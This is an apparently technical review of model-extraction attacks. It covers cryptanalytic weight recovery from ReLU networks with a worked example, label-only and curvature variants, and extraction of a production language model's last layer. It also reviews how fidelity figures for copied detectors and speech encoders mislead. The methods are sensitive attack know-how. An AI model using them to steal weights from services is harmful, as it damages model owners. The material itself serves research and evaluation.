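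Most of these attacks need a network that uses ReLU as its activation function, the non-linear step each neuron applies to its weighted sum. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron is either on or off.

### A network with two neurons

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, set out the basic method. Suppose the victim has two inputs, two hidden neurons (A and B) and one output:

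f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) + 5·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

The attacker knows only that the network has two ReLU neurons, but can send any input and read the exact output.

The attacker starts by holding x₂ at 0 and varying x₁. The output is 0 at x₁ = −2, 5 at 0, 10 at 1, 26 at 3 and 37 at 4. The graph is made of straight pieces, with slope 0 up to x₁ = −1, slope 5 from there to x₁ = 2, and slope 11 beyond. At each kink, one neuron switches on or off. A binary search along the line finds both kinks.

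At the kink (2, 0), the slope rises by 6 in the x₁ direction, from 5 to 11, and by 12 in the x₂ direction, from −15 to −3. Neuron B is on throughout this neighbourhood and adds the same amount to the slope on both sides, so the change comes only from neuron A. It equals A's incoming weights (2 and 4) times its outgoing weight (3). The attacker doesn't know the outgoing weight, but the ratio 6 : 12 shows that A's incoming weights are in the ratio 1 : 2, so the attacker writes them as (1, 2). A's weighted sum plus its constant is zero at the kink, so with these weights the constant must be −(1·2 + 2·0) = −2.

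At the other kink, (−1, 0), the slope changes by 5 in the x₁ direction and 15 in the x₂ direction. The usual measurement gives only the size of a change, so the weights could be (1, 3) or (1, −3). When we move along both directions at once, the slope changes by 10, whereas weights of the same sign would have given 5 + 15 = 20. So B's weights are (1, −3), and its constant is 1.

The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its kink each neuron is on, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) produce the same change of slope. To find out for A, they step away from (2, 0) in the direction (3, 1), which leaves B's weighted sum unchanged. The output at (2.3, 0.1) is 18. At (1.7, −0.1) it is 15, the same as at the kink, so A is off on that side. After the same test for B, the attacker can compute both hidden values for any input, and a few more queries give the outgoing weights:

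f̂(x₁, x₂) = 6·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 5·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

A's incoming weights are half the victim's and its outgoing weight is double, but f̂ and f are equal everywhere.

### Deeper networks

For a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its output on their own machine and attacks the second layer as if it were the first. The second layer is harder to recover because the attacker can't set its inputs freely. About half of the first-layer neurons are off for any given input, which hides the weights connecting them to the second layer, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same second-layer neuron.

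Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. They added a step that roughly doubles the number of correct bits in the layers already recovered.

Their largest victim was a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 weights. They copied it with about 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the victim's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Copying a deeper network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries.

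These results depend on strict conditions. The attacker must know the architecture, be free to send any input and receive the unprocessed output. The victim model must compute in 64-bit arithmetic and use only ReLU activations. Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU condition fundamental.

Finding each neuron's "on" side was the slowest step in deep networks, because in the general case the attacker had to try exponentially many combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed the exponential search and tested its method on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. But *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out that this test covered only finding the "on" sides, not recovering the weights' values. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) worked on keeping errors small in deeper layers, and made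 partial weights in the third layer of one test network about ten times more precise.

### Victims that return only a label

As Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*, a label from K categories carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten digits. The attacker can't measure slopes directly from labels alone, so they follow the decision boundary instead. The boundary is straight until a neuron switches, where it bends, and the attacker uses these bends in place of the kinks in the model's output. Finding each point on the boundary takes a binary search, so the attack needs many queries.

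Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the slowest part of this attack, which is working out which bends belong to the same neuron. Their targets included a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional digit reader. The last row of the table comes from an earlier attack that used LeNet-5's raw scores.

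| Victim | Answer | Part recovered | Queries | Hours | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Label | Layer 1 | 21 million | 0.05 | 2⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fully connected | Label | Layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 2⁻⁴¹ |
| Fully connected | Label | 26 of 64 neurons in layer 3 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 2⁻³⁶ |
| LeNet-5, max-pooling | Label | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 | 2⁻³⁶ |
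| LeNet-5, max-pooling | Raw scores | Convolutional layers | 160 million | 42.1 | 2⁻²⁷ |

The label-only attack is remarkably precise, but it used around 800,000 queries for each weight in LeNet-5's convolutional layers, of which there are only about 2,550. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which improves another step of label-only attacks, shrinks its test images to 8 × 8 pixels.

### Pooling and unknown architectures

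Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a picture, which creates a second kind of kink where two values in a window tie. The change of slope there gives the difference between two neurons' weights rather than the weights of one. But in a convolutional layer, those two neurons apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at different positions in the picture. Each tie therefore gives an equation about the same few weights, and the attacker can combine the equations from every position.

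Attackers can also recover the weights without knowing the architecture, at least for small ReLU networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width, start the attack and look for signs that the guess is wrong. For example, if the layer has 5 neurons and the attacker guesses 8, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

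Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do something similar for convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A neuron in a convolutional layer has non-zero weights only for the patch of pixels it covers. That patch is the same size as the kernel, and the spacing between patches matches how far the kernel moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw scores and from labels.

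### Smooth activations and transformer blocks

Many current networks use GELU or SiLU, which curve smoothly and so have no kink to find. According to the 2020 and 2023 papers, their attacks would fail on smooth functions.

Networks that use variants of ReLU with a kink are easier to extract. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted networks that use PReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with 0. Their attack worked even when the victim returned only its top few probabilities. They also found that attacks of this type fail on highly expansive networks, whose layers widen sharply.

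Biswas and colleagues tested their attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers that use Leaky ReLU, a close relative of PReLU. The rebuilt networks agreed with the victims on only 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, although the attack had access to gradients, hidden values and some of the true weights. Copies trained in the ordinary way have exceeded 90% agreement on CIFAR-10, though with different victims.

When a network uses smooth activation functions, the curvature of its output can reveal its weights. Suppose neurons A and B used GELU. The curvature of the output at any point is a 2 × 2 table of second derivatives. A neuron with weights (1, 2) adds some multiple of the table of their products, [1, 2; 2, 4], and one with weights (1, −3) adds some multiple of [1, −3; −3, 9]. If the multiples are 2 and 1, the attacker measures [3, 1; 1, 17]. Many pairs of neurons could produce that table, but usually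 only one pair fits several tables with different multiples.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) applies this method to small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The attack targets the feed-forward block, the two-layer network that each transformer layer applies to one position at a time. Each number in the block's output is a different weighted sum of the same neurons, so 8,193 queries were enough to build 16 curvature tables. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true weight directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU.

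A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so this recovery is far less precise than that of the ReLU attacks. Hasan and Vassilev then used more queries to fit the block's remaining weights and put the rebuilt block into the victim. The resulting classifier agreed with the original on just over 92% of images, even though every other block came unchanged from the victim.

A bigger limitation is that their attacker sends chosen vectors directly into the block, which an ordinary service doesn't allow. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could do this when a provider splits a model between machines. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also attacks blocks taken out of their network. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) recovered the weights of two complete small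 language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, with differences from the originals mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². However, it broke a protocol for private computation rather than attacking a public interface.

### Do the attacks still need 64-bit arithmetic?

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) that polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision models, typically 64-bit, and target only relatively small or simple ReLU networks whose layers don't widen. Much of this is now too strong, but the limit to relatively small networks still holds.

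Numerical precision matters because the attacker measures tiny differences between outputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so a small enough difference disappears. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by using the whole output vector. When one neuron switches, the slope of every output changes by the same weight vector, multiplied by a different factor for each output. A network with ten outputs therefore gives ten noisy readings of the same weights, and combining them requires no extra queries. This improved weight recovery at 64, 32 and 16 bits, most clearly at 32.

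Rounding the output is a similar obstacle. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which rounding stopped the original attack until the attacker compared inputs that were further apart. Hasan and Vassilev found the same with curvature, where rounding greatly reduced the match but a larger step brought it back to 0.92.

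The other restrictions have loosened too. Shen and colleagues extracted some networks with widening layers, and attacks on smooth activations exist, at least for isolated blocks. But the networks attacked are still tiny. The protected networks that Wu and colleagues attacked were digit classifiers, and those with two hidden layers were 8 to 64 neurons wide. Liu and colleagues mention an attack that worked through deeper convolutional networks, layer by layer, from raw scores. Extracting a commercial model would require removing all the restrictions at once, which none of these attacks does.

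### Testing the conditions on a detector

None of the attacks described here recovered the weights of a working detector or speech encoder. The 2026 papers on label-only attacks and unknown architectures cover fully connected networks and convolutional classifiers in their histories of the field. Judging how well the method would work on other models therefore requires checking whether they meet its conditions.

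| Condition | Detector service | Speech encoder service |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in tiny steps | 8-bit pixels, steps of 1/255 | 16-bit samples, steps of 1/32,768 |
| Unprocessed output | No, only the boxes left after thresholds and NMS | Yes, if it returns a vector for every frame |
| Piecewise linear activation | Some ResNet-based detectors; recent YOLO versions use SiLU | No, HuBERT and WavLM use GELU |
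| Small network | No, 3.2 million weights in the smallest YOLOv8 | No, about 95 million weights |

NMS resembles max-pooling in that both keep the strongest candidate, but NMS makes the attack harder. Max-pooling's output stays continuous when two values tie, because the values are equal, whereas two boxes with equal confidence have different positions, so the output coordinates jump when the winner changes. The attacker can't measure a slope across a jump, and so has to work in small neighbourhoods of an image where the same candidate keeps winning and stays above the confidence threshold.

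Inside such a neighbourhood, the confidence score is still useful. Detectors usually compute it with a sigmoid function, which an attacker can undo to recover the raw score. For example, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The threshold might also help, because the point where a box vanishes is a boundary that the attacker could follow, as in a label-only attack. This is speculative, and the attacker would first need a way to tell a box that falls below the threshold from one that NMS deletes.

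Rounding looks more serious for detectors than for small classifiers. Google's sample scores have a few decimal places, and some services give coordinates in whole pixels. The known remedy is to compare inputs that are further apart, but there must be no other kink between them. Carlini and colleagues' digit classifier had only 128 neurons, whereas a ResNet-50 processing a 640 × 640 picture computes about 6.6 million values (320 × 320 × 64) in its first layer, each with its own kink. Changing only a few pixels affects fewer of these values, but the effects spread in later layers.

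Convolution does reduce the number of unknowns. The same first layer of ResNet-50 has only 9,408 weights, because all those values share 64 kernels. The RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN detectors in the SODM experiments used this backbone. They fit the method better than YOLOv5, YOLOv7 or YOLOv8 because ResNet-50 uses ReLU, while those YOLO models use SiLU.

The number of queries needed to extract a whole detector's weights is very uncertain. If it grew in proportion to the number of weights, the smallest YOLOv8 would take about 95 million queries at Carlini and colleagues' rate of 30 queries per weight, or about 2.6 trillion at the label-only rate for LeNet-5. Neither estimate accounts for smooth activations or for errors that build up over dozens of layers.

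### Testing the conditions on a speech encoder

A speech encoder returns a long unfiltered vector for every frame, the kind of output that Abad and colleagues exploit. Audio also lets the attacker make finer changes to the input than an 8-bit image does.

The network itself is much harder to attack. GELU has no kinks, and the curvature method needs direct access to a feed-forward block. That method also uses 2d² + 1 queries for each point it examines, where d is the length of the block's input. This comes to Hasan and Vassilev's 8,193 queries when d = 64, but 1,179,649 when d = 768.

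Layer normalisation and attention also make a transformer's weights harder to recover. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector and divides by its spread, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). This discards the input's scale and makes the network nonlinear even between kinks. Attention mixes the frames using weights that depend on the audio. Hasan and Vassilev's attack avoids both by starting inside the feed-forward block.

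An interface that returned every layer's output would help the attacker a great deal. They would see the input and output of each transformer layer and could try to rebuild the layers one at a time, each with about 7 million weights in the base versions. But the curvature method requires choosing the vectors that enter a layer, and the attacker can choose only the audio. Finding audio that produces a particular vector five layers in is hard. The attacker could instead use ordinary training to fit a copy of each layer to the observed vectors, which might closely reproduce the layer's behaviour without recovering its weights.

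### The last layer of a language model

Attackers have recovered weights from commercial language models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) list this among the known attacks on such services in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 security studies. The best-known example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. Its method is simpler than following kinks and doesn't depend on the activation function.

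A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, one per token. Suppose h is 2, there are three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Every list of scores then has the form (a, b, a + b), such as (2, 5, 7), (1, 1, 2) or (4, 0, 4). At most two of the lists an attacker collects can be linearly independent, which reveals that h is 2. All the lists lie in one plane, and that plane determines W up to an unknown invertible 2 × 2 matrix.

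The method works only if the model has more outputs than internal numbers. Babbage has an h of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000. A speech recogniser that predicts letters from HuBERT's vectors has an h of 768 and only about 30 outputs. Its answers can fill the whole 30-dimensional space, so an attacker can't recover h or W from them. The method also fails on the encoder alone, because the last matrix in its final feed-forward block turns 3,072 numbers into only 768.

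Recognisers that output word pieces are closer to language models. OpenAI's Whisper has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a hidden size h of at most 1,280, so a service that returned every token's score would expose the last layer. But that layer is in the decoder and would reveal almost nothing about the encoder.

In detectors with 80 categories, the scoring layer usually has at least 80 inputs. Some detectors have more outputs than inputs if the box outputs are counted too. The small version of YOLOv5, for example, turns 128 numbers into 255 at each cell of its finest grid, which would be enough for the attack. But the service leaves most of the 255 numbers out of its response, so the attacker never sees them together.

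### Physical side channels

Someone who owns a device with a built-in model, such as a smart camera, can measure the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions while the model runs. They try many values for a weight, calculate how each would affect the measurements over many inputs, and keep the one that fits best. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers individual 32-bit weights this way, starting with 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2 and narrowing them down to the exact bits. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker stealing whole classifiers with knowledge of the architecture and noise-free measurements. Matching the original model's accuracy took 5,000 measured runs for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, but 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 used in many detectors. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than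 10 million runs.

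## What the reported fidelity figures measure

Recovered weights are easy to check because they give the victim's outputs on any input, but a copy of a model's behaviour is harder to judge. In classifier papers, 93% fidelity usually means that the copy gives the same answer as the victim on 93% of test images. Zhang and colleagues report 93% fidelity for a detector, meaning that the copy's test score is 93% of the victim's. The evaluation of the attack on speech encoders relies mainly on scores from other tasks.

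### The formulas

Agreement is accuracy measured with the victim's answers as the correct labels. Many classifier papers don't report it. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.) tabulates 44 classifier attacks, 26 of which were reported with accuracy alone.

For detectors, the score ratio uses a score m such as mAP, measured against human labels:

score ratio = m(f̂) / m(f)

This formula does not compare the two models' outputs with each other. A copy can have a ratio of 100% even if its mistakes are entirely different from the victim's, and a copy that scores higher than the victim has a ratio above 100%.

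For a speech encoder, m is the score on a SUPERB task such as keyword spotting.

If the substitute scores s₀ before any queries and s after them, and the victim scores v, then

gap closed = (s − s₀) / (v − s₀)

Dividing the top and bottom by v gives (r − b) / (1 − b), where r is the score ratio and b = s₀/v is the ratio before any queries. The two measures are equal when the substitute scores zero before any queries. The higher its starting score, the more the score ratio overstates the improvement from the queries.

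### Copies that rank differently on each measure

Oliynyk and colleagues report both accuracy and agreement for their CIFAR-10 experiments, so the two measures can be compared on the same substitutes. Each row below describes a pre-trained ResNet-34 substitute trained on 45,000 images from the victim's data distribution.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Score ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
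| SimpleNet, a smaller network | 91.76% | 96.29% | 105% | 91.95% |
| ResNet-34 trained from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 103% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet | 97.14% | 96.49% | 99% | 96.84% |

The score ratio ranks the first copy best and the last worst, while agreement ranks them in the opposite order. The three copies are about equally accurate, so their ratios mostly reflect how weak each victim was.

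Two accurate classifiers will agree on most inputs even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. If their accuracies are a and b, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs. For the second row, this minimum is 0.9361 + 0.9667 − 1, or 90.28%. The copy's 93.50% agreement is only about three points higher.

Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two sources of agreement by measuring joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models classify correctly. In the last row, total agreement is 96.84% and joint accuracy is 95.37%, so the copy reproduced the victim's mistake on 1.47% of images. The victim was wrong on 2.86% of images, so the copy reproduced about half of its errors, which is much better evidence of copying than the total agreement.

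A weak victim also raises the ratio in the detector results. Li and colleagues got their highest ratio on driving scenes, 85.0%, against Fast R-CNN, their weakest victim. That copy had the lowest mAP50 of the six driving copies, at 0.523, while the others scored between 0.543 and 0.579. On everyday pictures, the ratio depends more on the victim than on the copy, because the copies all scored between 0.424 and 0.457 while the victims ranged from 0.554 to 0.697.

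Comparing ratios across victims can make random queries look better than MEAOD's full attack. Random queries gave a ratio of 72.2% against the Fast R-CNN victim for everyday pictures, while the full attack reached at most 71.3% against the stronger victims on the same dataset.

### How strict a box score to use

Zhang and colleagues publish six scores for each detector, so each copy has six possible "fidelity" figures. The table gives the ratios for SODM's headline copy and for the two attacks they reran.

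| Attack | mAP50 | mAP at IoU 0.75 | mAP50:95 | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODM | 93% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Imitated Detectors | 80% | 65% | 70% | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| Knockoff Nets | 27% | 5% | 14% | 13% | 16% | 14% |

The SODM copy finds nearly as many objects as its victim when loosely placed boxes count as correct, but it places boxes less precisely. Its 93% on this looser score might be enough for counting cars. A robot arm needs precise boxes to grasp objects, and on the stricter score that requires them, the copy is a fifth worse than its victim.

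The choice of score also affects the size of the claimed improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that SODM improves accuracy by 10% and fidelity by 13% over earlier work. These figures are the differences between SODM and Imitated Detectors in mAP50 (0.716 against 0.612) and in the corresponding fidelity ratios. On mAP50:95, the differences are about 5 and 10 points. The three attacks rank in the same order on both scores, with SODM first.

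MEAOD's ratios all use mAP50. It reports mAP50:95 for the copies but only mAP50 for their victims, so readers can't calculate the mAP50:95 ratio from its tables. If MEAOD's copies lose as much under mAP50:95 as SODM's did, its "over 70%" would be closer to 60%, but this is a guess from one other experiment.

### The gap closed on speech

The speech experiments include the substitute's scores before any queries, so the share of the gap closed can be calculated. For the copy of WavLM Base+ trained on 10 hours of the clips with the highest pre-training loss, the keyword-spotting score rose from 92.41% to 95.46%, and the victim scored 97.37%. The copy reached 95.46 / 97.37, or 98%, of the victim's score and closed (95.46 − 92.41) / (97.37 − 92.41) = 3.05 / 4.96, or about 61%, of the initial gap.

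Hsu and colleagues also trained a copy with unlimited queries, and the last column gives the gap closed by that copy.

| Task | No queries | Copy, 10 hours | Victim | Score ratio | Gap closed | Gap closed, unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 92.41 | 95.46 | 97.37 | 98% | 61% | 79% |
| Intent | 77.91 | 92.33 | 99.00 | 93% | 68% | 84% |
| Emotion | 57.70 | 63.71 | 68.65 | 93% | 55% | 58% |
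| Diarization (error) | 7.86 | 7.23 | 3.50 | see below | 14% | 26% |

By score ratio, keyword spotting is the most successful theft. By gap closed, it is intent classification, where the substitute started much further behind.

A ratio can easily mislead when the score is an error rate, as in diarization. The copy's error is about twice the victim's, yet subtracting both errors from 100 and dividing gives 92.77 / 96.50, or 96%, which makes the copy look excellent. The queries removed only 0.63 of the 4.36 points of error that separated the substitute from WavLM.

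The last column helps to explain the shortfalls. On emotion, 10 hours of queries closed 55% of the gap and unlimited queries closed only 58%, so more audio from the same source would hardly have helped. The small two-layer substitute was probably the limit. Keyword spotting and intent could still have gained 16 to 18 points from more queries.

The gap closed can also be negative. It was −12% for the HuBERT copy that six minutes of random clips made worse, even though that copy's intent accuracy was still 77% of HuBERT's.

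The gap closed magnifies noise when the gap is small. WavLM led the untouched substitute by only 4.96 points on keyword spotting, so a one-point change in the copy's score moves the gap closed by 20 points. The copy scored 94.35% with random clips, which gives a gap closed of 39% instead of 61%. Since each figure comes from a single run, the 22-point difference between the two ways of choosing clips is less reliable than it looks.

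### Agreement between speech encoders

Hsu and colleagues measure agreement but plot it only for keyword spotting with WavLM as the victim. They report similar results for the intent and emotion tasks.

Two encoders almost never return identical vectors, so testers compare them on a downstream task. They train one small classifier on the victim's vectors and another on the copy's, then count how often the two predict the same keyword. Both classifiers learn from the task's true labels, so they tend to agree whether or not any copying took place. Before any queries, accuracy was 97.37% with the victim, WavLM, and 92.41% with the substitute, so the two classifiers must have agreed on at least 97.37 + 92.41 − 100, or 89.78%, of the inputs. After 10 hours of queries, the same calculation gives at least 92.83%.

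A more demanding test would train the small network only on the victim's vectors and then feed it the copy's predictions of those vectors. Tamber and colleagues ran this kind of test on text encoders by comparing search queries encoded by the copy with passages encoded by the victim. It should be possible for speech too, because the copy has prediction heads that imitate three of the victim's layers. Even a good encoder would probably fail this test if it had been trained independently of the victim.

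### Measuring agreement between detectors

None of the detector attack papers described here report agreement between the copy and the victim. One way to measure it is to run the victim on the test images, treat its boxes as the correct labels, and compute the copy's mAP against them, which would be 1 for a perfect copy.

A toy example shows what the usual score ratio misses. A detector and its copy are run on six pictures to find dogs, and four of the pictures contain one. Each detector produces three correct boxes and one false box, and gives the false box its lowest confidence score. The copy's highest-scoring boxes are those in pictures 2 and 3.

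| Picture | What it shows | Victim's answer | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | Dog | Nothing |
| 2 | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| 3 | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | Nothing | Dog |
| 5 | Fox | Dog | Nothing |
| 6 | Cat | Nothing | Dog |

Each detector finds three of the four dogs before making a mistake, so each has an average precision of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 against the true labels. The false box comes last and doesn't lower the score. The score ratio is therefore 100%.

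If the victim's four boxes are the labels, the copy matches the boxes in pictures 2 and 3, misses those in pictures 1 and 5, and adds two that the victim never drew. Its average precision is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This copy would mislead someone studying the victim's errors, because it finds the dog that the victim missed and mistakes a cat for a dog, whereas the victim mistook a fox for one.

The copy's score against the victim's list of boxes depends on the confidence threshold for that list. A threshold near zero would fill the list with boxes to which the victim gave very low confidence, and the copy would lose points for leaving them out. The real service's threshold is a sensible choice, and a paper would have to report it.

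Koda and Morikawa provide another building block in their work on identifying stolen detectors. They treat two boxes as the same object if the category matches and the IoU exceeds a threshold η, and then measure the disagreement as

d = 1 − IoU(victim's box, copy's box)

If the copy's boxes in pictures 2 and 3 overlap the victim's with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.8, the average d is 0.15. This average suits its purpose, but it ignores objects that only one detector found. A tester could also report the share of boxes that were matched, 2M / (n₁ + n₂), where M is the number of matched pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the two detectors' box counts. In the toy example this is 4 / 8, or 0.5. Unlike mAP, the share stays the same when the two detectors swap roles.

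An attacker could compute all of these without human labels, since the victim's outputs serve as the reference answers. Running the test images through the victim would use up queries, though, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend in their review that a validation set labelled by the victim count toward the query budget.

### Controls that are missing

The share of the gap closed depends on the substitute's score before any queries, which SODM and the main text of MEAOD do not report. MEAOD's YOLOv5 copy reaches 71.3% of the victim's score on everyday pictures. If it had started at half the victim's score, the queries would have closed (0.713 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 43%, of the gap. If it had started at zero, they would have closed 71%.

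MEAOD reports results for a copy trained on random pictures. Its full attack closed 24% of the gap between that copy and the victim on everyday pictures, and 35% on driving scenes. These figures measure how much careful querying improves on random querying, rather than the total benefit of querying.

Koda and Morikawa's human-label control shows a weakness in the score ratio. On traffic signs, the copy and the control both reached 85% of the victim's mAP50, so a paper could report 85% "fidelity" for a model trained without copying the victim.

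The reported figures also lack repeated runs. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a strong attacker who knows the exact training set-up runs the same attack on a classifier twice, changing only random elements such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Where the two copies disagree, chance decided the answer, so this kind of attack can't guarantee a match with the victim there.

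The same idea would give detector agreement a scale. A tester could retrain the victim with a different random seed and measure how well the two versions agree. A copy that agreed with the victim equally well would be about as faithful as retraining allows. A detector trained on human labels from elsewhere would set the lower end of the scale.

### Which figures can be compared

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues propose rules for comparing attacks on classifiers and argue that these rules also apply in other fields. Two attacks are comparable only if the attackers start with the same knowledge of the victim's data, outputs and architecture, and the test data is the same. Papers should report the victim's accuracy, since the copy's means little without it, and which models were pre-trained and on what data. Few comparisons are valid under these rules even among classifiers, because the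 largest group of papers with matching attacker knowledge contains at most 11 of the 47.

By these rules, the MEAOD and random-choice rows for one victim are comparable, since the attacker's knowledge, test images and budget are the same. Both the MEAOD and SODM papers include victims that detect the 20 VOC categories, but their results are not comparable, because one tests on COCO images and the other on VOC images, and one attacker has a pool of real images while the other generates them. SODM's 93% is therefore not evidence that it outperforms MEAOD, which has 71%.

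Zhang and colleagues describe Knockoff Nets and Imitated Detectors as grey-box attacks, so comparing them with SODM breaks the rule that attackers should have equal knowledge. If anything, the mismatch favours the grey-box attacks, so a better result for SODM is still meaningful. The more serious worry is that the grey-box attacks may have been poorly tuned.

In the speech experiments, clip-selection methods can be compared within one victim and one budget, but the two victims differ in how well the attacker's audio matches their training data. The HuBERT attacker queries with HuBERT's own training recordings, which the review would class as original data. The WavLM attack may be more similar than it looks, because LibriSpeech's 960 hours are only about 1% of WavLM's training audio, so an overlap of up to 1.1% could include every clip in the attacker's pool.

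The review also suggests dividing the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set. MEAOD's 10,000 queries come to 0.16 per training image on driving scenes. SODM's listed 8,993 come to 1.6 per image, not counting the COCO images used to pre-train its victim. Ten hours of audio is about 1% of HuBERT's training data and 0.01% of WavLM's.

The table below summarizes the main results. The MEAOD rows give the lowest and highest ratio on each dataset, and the speech results use 10 hours of the highest-loss clips. Accuracies, error rates and Koda and Morikawa's scores are out of 100. A dash in the last column means that neither agreement nor the gap closed is available.

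| Attack | Victim | Queries | Score | Victim → copy | Score ratio | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues, real images | ResNet-34 from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | Accuracy | 93.61 → 96.67 | 103% | Agreement 93.50% |
| Same, real images | Pre-trained ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | Accuracy | 97.14 → 96.49 | 99% | Agreement 96.84% |
| Same, generated images | Pre-trained ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | Accuracy | 97.14 → 73.81 | 76% | Agreement 74.00% |
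| MEAOD, Li and colleagues | YOLOv3, COCO | 10,000 | mAP50 | 0.653 → 0.424 | 65% | – |
| MEAOD | Fast R-CNN, COCO | 10,000 | mAP50 | 0.554 → 0.447 | 81% | – |
| MEAOD | YOLOv7, nuImages | 10,000 | mAP50 | 0.794 → 0.554 | 70% | – |
| MEAOD | Fast R-CNN, nuImages | 10,000 | mAP50 | 0.615 → 0.523 | 85% | – |
| SODM, Zhang and colleagues | RetinaNet, VOC | 8,993 | mAP50 | 0.769 → 0.716 | 93% | – |
| SODM | RetinaNet, VOC | 8,993 | mAP50:95 | 0.537 → 0.429 | 80% | – |
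| SODM, filtered | RetinaNet, VOC | 8,390 | mAP50 | 0.769 → 0.689 | 90% | – |
| SODM, filtered | RetinaNet, VOC | 8,390 | mAP50:95 | 0.537 → 0.416 | 77% | – |
| Imitated Detectors, rerun | RetinaNet, VOC | 12,000 | mAP50 | 0.769 → 0.612 | 80% | – |
| Imitated Detectors, rerun | RetinaNet, VOC | 12,000 | mAP50:95 | 0.537 → 0.376 | 70% | – |
| Knockoff Nets, rerun | RetinaNet, VOC | 35,780 | mAP50 | 0.769 → 0.207 | 27% | – |
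| Knockoff Nets, rerun | RetinaNet, VOC | 35,780 | mAP50:95 | 0.537 → 0.073 | 14% | – |
| Plain extraction, Koda and Morikawa | YOLOv8s, VOC | 2,259 | mAP50 | 70.75 → 67.38 | 95% | Human-label control 101% |
| Plain extraction | YOLOv8s, traffic signs | 692 | mAP50 | 96.60 → 82.41 | 85% | Human-label control 85% |
| Plain extraction | YOLOv8s, COCO subset | 4,447 | mAP50 | 64.82 → 52.29 | 81% | Human-label control 82% |
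| *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* | Box coordinates | "Reasonable" | No figure in abstract | – | – | – |
| OD-Copycat, Leao | Object detector | Generated images | Victim's performance | – | Over 83% | – |
| Hsu and colleagues | WavLM Base+ | 10 hours | Keyword accuracy | 97.37 → 95.46 | 98% | Gap closed 61% |
| Same | WavLM Base+ | 10 hours | Intent accuracy | 99.00 → 92.33 | 93% | Gap closed 68% |
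| Same | WavLM Base+ | 10 hours | Emotion accuracy | 68.65 → 63.71 | 93% | Gap closed 55% |
| Same | WavLM Base+ | 10 hours | Diarization error | 3.50 → 7.23 | Error 2.1 times as high | Gap closed 14% |
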